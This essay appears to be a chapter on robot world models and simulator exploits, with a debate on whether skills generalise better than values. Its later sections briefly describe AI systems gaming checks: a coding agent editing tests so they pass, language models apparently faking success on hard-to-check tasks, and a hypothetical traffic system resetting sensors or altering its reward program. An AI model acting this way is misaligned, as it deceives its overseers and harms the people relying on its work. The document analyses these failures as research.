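The actuator nets described earlier predicted motor torques and left the rest to a physics engine. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained a network to predict the motion of the whole robot. For ANYmal, 45 numbers describe each state: the body's speed, rotation and tilt, and the angle, speed and torque of each of its 12 joints. The simulator then works in a loop:

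1. The network receives the last 32 states and commands, or about 0.6 seconds of motion.
2. It predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later, along with contacts between the robot and the ground.
3. A program calculates the reward from this prediction, and the policy uses the predicted state to choose its next command.
4. The prediction and the command join the history, the oldest entry drops out, and the loop repeats.

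Researchers call motion produced this way "imagined". Li and colleagues ran 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, or two seconds, before each policy update. Training the network took 50 minutes and training the policy another 5, compared with 10 minutes for a policy trained in a physics engine. The two policies followed speed commands equally well on a real robot. However, the six million steps that trained the network came from a physics simulator, so the network may have learned that simulator's faults.

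### How errors compound

After the first few steps, the network works mostly from its own predictions. Suppose each prediction adds a new error e, and each step multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps, the total is

error = e × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

After 100 steps, the total error is about 43 times e if a is 0.98, because old errors fade, and about 312 times e if a is 1.02, because they grow.

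The way a network is trained affects whether small disturbances grow or shrink in its predictions. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the ANYmal network and trained some copies to predict a single step from recorded states and others on chains of eight of their own predictions. The single-step networks had 14% less error than the eight-step networks when predicting one step ahead, but 2.6 times as much at 100 steps. The measured growth rates imply that a small disturbance would more than triple over two seconds in a single-step network but shrink by more than half in an eight-step one.

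Over two seconds, in which the robot walked about 1.5 metres, even the eight-step networks misplaced it by 0.51 metres on average. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of 0.45 metres.

Prediction errors would compound even if the policy stayed close to the recorded motion, but training also rewards it for moving away. A physics engine applies gravity to every pose, whereas a network learns the effect of gravity only from examples, and nothing constrains its predictions for poses unlike those examples. Some of those predictions will be too favourable, and the policy will learn to exploit them as it would any other simulator error.

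Li and colleagues found that imagined rewards rose above the true ones early in training. In their online tests, with a simulated robot standing in for a real one, policies exploited small errors in the network and caused more than 20 failures on average. They judged this too dangerous to repeat on hardware.

### Fireballs that never formed

In an early case, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a network on recordings of 10,000 games of a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The player in the recordings moved at random. The network learned to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained an agent entirely inside the network, giving it one point for every time step it survived, up to 2,100.

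In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could also read the network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

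Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The network assigned probabilities to several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controlled how often the program drew a less likely one. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average imagined score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
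| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, so the agent learned nothing useful and scored slightly lower in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made the network's response to any particular movement less predictable, so exploits were harder to find. Too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

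The temperature that gave the highest score in the learned simulator produced the agent with the lowest score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing every agent in the real game, which takes little effort for Doom but a lot for a robot.

### An audit of the ANYmal simulator

Singh's audit, from November 2026, also tested whether a learned simulator that predicts well produces policies that can walk. Li and colleagues had released one trained network and a 200-second recording (10,000 steps) of a simulated ANYmal trotting on flat ground without falling. Singh trained new networks on the recording, trained policies inside them, and tested the policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. To check that model, Singh ran the walking policy that Li and colleagues had released in it, and the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

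The policies trained in Singh's single-network simulators fell in all 80 physics tests. Inside the simulators, the same policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. In a pilot test, three of them had imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1. A policy trained in the released network had an imagined return of only 2.1, but it fell in just 10% of its physics tests.

The recording contained no falls, so the networks had no example of one to learn from. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the released policy.

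Singh then trained networks on a broader set of recordings, with six million steps from the MuJoCo model, including heavy noise and random motion. One network predicted that model's motion better than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the released policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes inside the new network and in none inside the released one. Singh later found two mistakes in how he had trained these networks, so the result doesn't show that more data is useless.

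In a further experiment, Singh avoided those mistakes by starting from the released network and fine-tuning it on motion from the MuJoCo model. Singh tested 18 of the resulting copies, each with two or three new policies. All 18 predicted more accurately than the released network, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them gave failing policies, including the three with the lowest eight-step error. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause failure.

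Singh doesn't know why better predictions went with worse policies. One possible reason is that the test recordings came from a policy that could already walk, while a policy in training goes through many other states. The tests may also have been too short, since only 2 of the 18 copies improved at 100 steps, the length of an imagined run. But even the error at 100 steps didn't clearly predict which copies would produce walking policies.

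The most useful check was to run the released policy inside each copy and measure how well it followed its speed commands. Ranking the copies by this measure matched how well their own policies walked much more closely than ranking them by eight-step error did. The check requires a working policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have. It may also measure only how far each copy had changed from the released network.

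Singh, a single independent author, audited one robot with one gait and ran no hardware tests. Singh's networks trained on about 0.1% as much data as the original network, and no other group has reproduced the results. Policies trained with the original network did run on real robots, so the audit is better evidence of how a learned simulator can fail than of how often this happens.

### Penalising disagreement

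The usual defence is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a warning. Where recordings are plentiful, the networks should make similar predictions. Elsewhere they have to guess, and their guesses often differ. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, subtract this disagreement from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement

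The weight λ sets how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose a policy can walk, stand still or exploit an error in the simulator:

| Behaviour | Imagined reward | Disagreement | Adjusted, λ = 0.5 | Adjusted, λ = 1 | Adjusted, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Stand still | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exploit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The exploit scores highest with the smallest weight, walking scores highest with the middle one, and standing still scores highest with the largest. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with ANYmal. At weights of 0.5 or less, policies earned high imagined rewards but collided or failed to walk when tested outside the network. A weight of 1 worked, but at 2 or more the robot stood in place or barely moved.

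They also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from a real ANYmal, which again included no falls, and ran it on the robot. They warn that the penalty alone was not enough for fully stable learning. The real recordings lacked reliable information about contacts. Adding simulated data made training more stable, but generating that data requires the physics engine the method was meant to replace.

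The penalty also depends on how well disagreement reflects error. Singh found that disagreement in the released network ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. If the disagreement were an accurate standard deviation, the true value would fall within that distance of the prediction about 68% of the time. It did so only 4.6% of the time, on recordings that may have been part of the network's training data.

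No single λ is right for a whole imagined run, because the disagreement is too small by a factor that grows with the number of steps. To cover 68% of outcomes, it had to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. A larger λ would correct the problem only if the factor were constant. One cause is that the ensemble's five predictors share most of their parameters, so they can make the same mistake. Five networks trained separately were about twice as well calibrated, but their disagreement was still far too small.

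### Simulators that generate video

Policies that act on camera images need a simulator that produces images. Many teams now adapt video generators for this, training them to predict what the cameras will show after each command. So far, teams have mainly used these models to compare policies without running each one on a robot.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) checked a learned simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight policies accurately on five tasks for a two-armed robot, but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. When the researchers changed the background or the objects, the correlation between one policy's predicted and real success rates was 0.86. They also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one simulated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for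 a block, and the researchers reproduced this in the real world with props. Simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Other systems overestimate how well policies perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two video models with real runs of three policies and found that both models made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. Its training method cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots.

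A video model that produces realistic images isn't necessarily a reliable test of a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models using 324,000 short predicted clips, chained together into full attempts at a task. The best evaluators were the models that kept following the robot's commands over long runs, rather than those with the most lifelike frames. *Physical Canvas* (2026) similarly reports that adding training signals about the state of the scene raised the average correlation between the model's evaluations and real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89 across four tasks.

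*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest agreement, a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 540 evaluations, but on an easier test. Its network predicted the outcome from the first image and the sequence of actions. The policies never acted on the generated images, so they could not react to the network's mistakes or exploit them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an artefact.

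That risk is greater when a policy trains inside the video model. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a policy meant to grasp a cube initially learned to move in front of it instead, because the video model predicted that movement badly. The researchers added recordings of the policy's real attempts to the training data, and the next policy grasped the cube more precisely.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, measured the value of such updates, using the LIBERO benchmark in place of the real world. Before the update, success in imagined runs could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. Retraining the video model on 1,500 earlier runs and 1,000 runs of the improved policy led to a final success rate of 82.5%, compared with 77.5% when all 2,500 runs came from the original policy. The source of the recordings therefore mattered as well as their number. They also started some imagined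 runs just before the difficult part of a task, which left fewer steps for errors to build up.

Jiang and colleagues then tested their method on two real robot arms, running 30 trials of each of three tasks on each arm. The average success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise Piper arm.

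## Whether feedback about skill corrects itself

Policies have learned false skills, which work only in the simulator, in both hand-written physics engines and learned simulators. The robot cases support the claim that feedback corrects a false skill when somebody tries it outside the simulator, sees it fail and can still try again. This claim is narrower than the argument about AI risk that feedback about capability corrects its own errors while feedback about values does not.

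### The argument and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He starts from the idea that a question about how the world works has roughly one right answer. A learner with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training adjusts the learner to reduce the error. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". Goals have no single right answer of this kind. Two learners with different goals can behave identically on every training example and differ only in new situations.

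Yudkowsky concludes that skills carry over to new situations better than alignment (having the goals the makers intended). His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced abilities that eventually took people to the Moon, but it did not make people want as many descendants as possible.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that skills should carry over because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. But a learner can use those lessons to pursue almost any goal, so Soares calls the goal a free parameter.

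*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, describes a model that wrongly learns that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. Later it uses such an answer in code that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The code works badly, so the model finds and fixes the mistake. If training has also given the model a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, the model may notice this desire, but no code fails because of it. Whether the desire survives depends on what else the model wants.

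Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reaches the opposite conclusion because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also treat it as bad to be safe. However, Millidge concedes that a policy trained directly against a reward model (a network that scores its behaviour) may find cases that the network scores wrongly.

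Physics exploits arise in the same way, because training finds errors in whatever computes the score. Robotics also offers a partial test of caution. Researchers penalised a four-legged robot's policy for entering situations where its learned simulator was uncertain. A moderate penalty worked, but a large one made the robot stand still. The experiment tested caution about physics rather than values, but both kinds need a good estimate of what the system doesn't know.

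In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the comparison with evolution. Before culture, almost everything an individual learned was lost at death, and only genes passed to the next generation. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI training has no such bottleneck, so Pope expects no comparable jump in ability and thinks most alignment methods will keep working as systems improve. This weakens the evolutionary example but doesn't settle whether reality corrects false beliefs.

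Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also finds evolution a poor analogy but keeps the contrast between skills and values. Byrnes argues that there is endless evidence in the universe about whether a plan works, but none about whether it is good. How much this matters depends on how much AI systems learn without people checking each step.

### What physics exploits add to the debate

Physics exploits are an awkward case for Yudkowsky's argument, because a signal meant to teach a real skill taught one that works only in the simulator. For example, a simulated robot lets its feet sink into the floor so that the physics engine throws it forward. The policy fits the simulator well, so more practice there cannot reveal the error, which lies in the engineers' choice of simulator.

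Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a simulator that applied the exact rules of the game. A strategy that wins in that simulator therefore also wins a real game. No physics engine matches the world that exactly. People write both the physics engine and the reward, and can make mistakes in either. During training in simulation, feedback about skill thus depends on human work, much as feedback about values does.

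Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a false skill fails the first time it is used in the real world. A robot that tries to launch itself by pressing its feet into a concrete floor goes nowhere. Nobody has to design a clever test to discover this, whereas a system with the wrong values might pass every test its makers can think of. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* also notes that the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour on robots.

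But the policy doesn't correct itself when it fails. Its network usually stays fixed once it is on the robot, so the robot would keep pressing its feet into the concrete until somebody switched it off. People have to notice the failure, find its cause, change the simulator and retrain the policy.

This objection has less force against a system that can reason about its failures. A language model that controls a robot and keeps notes could delete from them a trick that doesn't work on hardware. Yudkowsky and the Goodfire essay mainly discuss these more general systems, whereas most policies in the robot cases are small networks that can't reason about why they failed. The exploits therefore don't refute the argument as it applies to more capable systems, but they show that a training signal about skill need not come from reality.

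The Goodfire essay acknowledges some of this, saying that a training environment is almost never what its designers think it is and that a system can correct a mistake only if it can see that its actions aren't working. It also argues that flawed environments still teach general skills. The evidence for this is mixed. Navigation policies trained with a faulty sliding rule did about as well on a real robot as those trained without it, so they had learned both to navigate and to slide. But the agents that made imagined fireballs disappear scored slightly below random play in the real game. A flawed simulator can teach a useful skill alongside an exploit, but if the exploit makes the skill unnecessary, the policy may never learn it.

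Two other results fit Soares's view that lessons shared by many tasks carry over best. Humanoid policies trained in three physics engines did somewhat better in a fourth than those trained in the best single engine. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose language model, has completed some tasks on real robots.

### Skill and values

None of these cases directly tests whether anything corrects wrong values. The closest parallel is a misspecified reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. A hardware test would not lower its score, as with the arm that tipped a cardboard box on end.

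This fits the claim that real-world feedback doesn't correct wrong goals, but it is only indirect evidence, because the arm did what it was rewarded for. Much of the argument about values concerns systems that end up with goals their training never specified, and nobody examined the robot policies for such goals. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains why training scores can't show whether a policy has them. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations.

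OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* comes closer to testing values. The researchers trained a model on documents meant to make it more aligned or less aligned. The two kinds of training produced different behaviour on tests close to the training data, but the difference disappeared on more realistic chat and agent tests. These are early results for one model and one method, and the study did not test whether experience in the world would correct the trained behaviour.

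*Making alignment a law of the universe* proposes changing the training environment so that being nice to people helps an AI achieve its goals. If kindness helps only because the training world differs from the real one, then, like a physics exploit, it works only in simulation. A model that was kind purely as a means to an end could find that kindness no longer helped in the real world and stop being kind. The plan would work only if the model came to value kindness for its own sake during training.

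### Three meanings of "self-correcting"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "self-correcting", which could describe one training run, a team's repeated attempts or a whole field over many years.

Nothing corrects a physics exploit within a single training run in simulation. Training raises J(π, simulation), the policy's expected return in the simulator, without using J(π, reality), its expected return in the real world. If engineers on two planets with different gravity used identical simulators and the same random numbers, their training runs would match step for step and produce the same policy, even if it worked on only one planet. If the policy drifted away from an exploit that raised its score, the score would fall and training would tend to push the policy back.

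Adding real runs can change this if there are enough of them. Suppose a share p of the training runs takes place on the robot. An exploit scores e in simulation and f on the robot, while an ordinary gait scores g in both. The exploit's average is (1 − p)e + pf, so the ordinary gait does better when

p > (e − g) / (e − f)

Suppose an exploit scores 12 in simulation and 0 on the robot, while the ordinary gait scores 6 on both. More than half of the training runs must then be on the real robot for the ordinary gait to have the higher average score. If a failed exploit damages the robot and counts as −48, just over a tenth is enough. But a tenth of a billion-step training run, at 50 steps per second, is about 23 days of continuous movement, plus time for repairs.

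The formula assumes that the policy can't distinguish the simulator from the real robot. If it can, it may use the exploit in simulation and the ordinary gait on the robot. The robot would then work well, but the simulated score would still be too high.

Policies with memory, such as the robot hand's, come closest to correcting themselves because they adjust while running. But they learned to adjust in simulators where conditions varied. If a policy has trained only on simulated floors that throw it forward, nothing in its training has pushed it to learn another way to walk.

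The second meaning, correction by an engineering team, has better support. Sims, Cheney's team and the developers of NERO each noticed an exploit and ended it by changing the simulator. But teams don't always fix the exploits they find. The collaboration on carbon structures broke up after a second exploit, and the researchers who reported the cartwheeling half-cheetah didn't propose a patch.

The published cases probably make teams look better at this than they are, because nobody can report an exploit that nobody noticed.

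Part of this cycle can run automatically, as in SimOpt, but only to correct parameters that the engineers included.

A whole field corrects itself more slowly, with both progress and repetition. One comment published with the Interconnects essay predicted that reinforcement learning would never control real robots, but policies trained this way now run on Spot, ANYmal and several humanoids. Researchers have also developed remedies, from Jakobi's random noise in the 1990s to today's varied simulators.

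Yet old faults return in new simulators. Collisions that created energy threw Sims's creatures into the air in 1994, and a similar fault shot a simulated can away from a robot in a 2026 study. Learned simulators have brought back policies that exploit prediction errors. Each new simulator needs its own checks, even for well-known types of fault.

Byrnes says a healthy science gets rid of wrong ideas when some researchers see the problem early from indirect hints, then gather direct evidence until the others can no longer deny it. This process needs tests against the real world. If a field ranks methods only by simulated scores, a method that exploits the simulator can stay near the top. Unreported bugs also slow the process, because the next team may have to rediscover them.

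### What correction requires

In the cases where people corrected a false skill, they depended on four conditions:

1. Someone tested the policy against something that didn't share the simulator's fault. A second physics engine may contain the same mistake, so a real robot is the more reliable test.
2. The failure was visible. A robot that can't move is hard to miss. One that walks 5% slower because its policy relied on too much friction might just seem to have a weak battery.
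3. The team could afford to repeat the test. One failure rarely identifies its cause, so engineers may need to change one part of the simulator, train again and return to the robot. Checking three possible causes with 20 trials each takes 60 trials.
4. The failure mattered to someone who could change the policy. A contest that ranks entries only by simulated score gives the entrants little reason to fix an exploit. Similarly, a delivery robot that blocks wheelchair users may still have a perfect delivery record, because its owner doesn't bear the cost.

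Meeting all four conditions makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. A team can still blame the wrong part of the simulator, or remove one exploit and leave another.

### Errors that escape correction

Short hardware tests often miss rare failures. Suppose a robot has one dangerous fall per 1,000 hours of use, on average. Twenty hours of testing would have about a 2% chance of catching one. If a company then sold 500 of these robots and each worked ten hours a day, there would be about five such falls every day. The company would learn about the problem only after the falls had endangered its customers.

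Slow damage is hard to detect for a similar reason. A policy that makes the joints tremble slightly may do as well as a smoother one in an eight-second trial, then wear out the gears over several months. By then, the team may have changed the policy twice, and heat or poor lubrication could also explain the damage.

Some tasks are too dangerous for trial and error in the real world. A surgical robot can't learn the limits of safe force by injuring patients. Researchers also kept one of the learned-simulator experiments off the real ANYmal because policies failed so often in a simulated version. Engineers have to rely more on simulation for such tasks, even though they have fewer chances to check it against reality.

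Yudkowsky makes a similar point about powerful AI. Developers can't let a system fail a thousand times at a task that would change the world, so they have to train it somewhere safer and cheaper. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reality corrects false beliefs, because a system gets no correction on a task it has never attempted. Yudkowsky answers that general reasoning has a simple core, so a system can learn it on safe tasks and apply it to dangerous ones. The robot cases don't show whether he is right, because most of the policies learned a single narrow skill.

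Good behaviour that the simulator underrates is even harder to find. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 gaits, of which ten would work very well on the robot. The simulator ranks five of those ten in its top 20 and the other five near the bottom. When the engineer tests the top 20 on the robot, five succeed and 15 fail. The 15 failures show which gaits the simulator overrated, but the results don't reveal the five good gaits near the bottom, because the engineer never tested them.

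In the study of flapping wings, researchers caught an error of this kind only because they also built wings that had scored low in simulation, including the one that turned out best.

A person or machine that wrongly expects something to work can discover the mistake by trying it, but one that wrongly expects it to fail usually won't try it, so the false belief can survive. This limits how far real-world feedback can correct errors. Deliberately testing a few low-scoring behaviours helps, but each test takes robot time away from a candidate that looks better.

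### False assumptions outside simulators

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2020, argue that the deeper problem behind physics exploits is a false assumption that an agent can use, rather than the bug itself. Systems that already work in the real world, where there is no simulated physics, can have the same problem. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a system that manages traffic may assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the software controlling the roads has no bugs or security holes. A capable system might find a flaw and use it to raise its score.

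Suppose the system's score depends on road sensors, and a bug lets it reset a sensor so that a crowded road appears empty. The score improves while drivers wait in a longer queue. As with a physics exploit, the designers were wrong about the environment, and training exploited the mistake. DeepMind's account of the shared cause is therefore convincing, and Thompson's circuit shows that a search can also exploit an error in real measuring equipment.

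A physics exploit stops working on a real robot because the simulator's bug doesn't exist in the real world. The traffic system's exploit keeps working after training because the sensor bug is present in its real environment. The system has learned correctly how the sensor behaves, so real-world feedback won't correct it, and someone has to compare the sensor readings with the actual queue.

The argument that false skills fail as soon as they are used in the real world is weaker for software. Interconnects describes digital tasks as cases where the simulation is the reality. A coding agent that learns to pass a program's tests by editing them can do the same in its job, and the faulty program may cause trouble only much later. Feedback in software can also arrive much faster than feedback from a moving robot, so an agent may repeat a trick many times before anyone notices.

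Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The essay suggests that models may learn to make their work appear successful because some training environments reward this, and that they seem to put little effort into tasks that are very hard to check. This is one observer's impression rather than a controlled test, but it concerns the tasks where failures are least likely to be corrected because they are hard to see.

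Moving from simulation to the real world can also create new ways to exploit the reward. An agent in an isolated simulator usually can't alter the program that computes its reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a system in the real world might change that program, or influence the people whose preferences it is meant to satisfy. For example, a traffic system could raise its satisfaction scores by steering people toward destinations that are easier to reach.

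Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them. Penalising a policy for relying on uncertain predictions is a partial answer, but it helps only if the agent can detect that its predictions are uncertain. It wouldn't stop the traffic system, which could predict the effects of the sensor bug with complete certainty. To correct the designers' assumption, the system would have to treat its improved score as a possible sign of error, as Feldt did when the simulated aircraft landed implausibly well.
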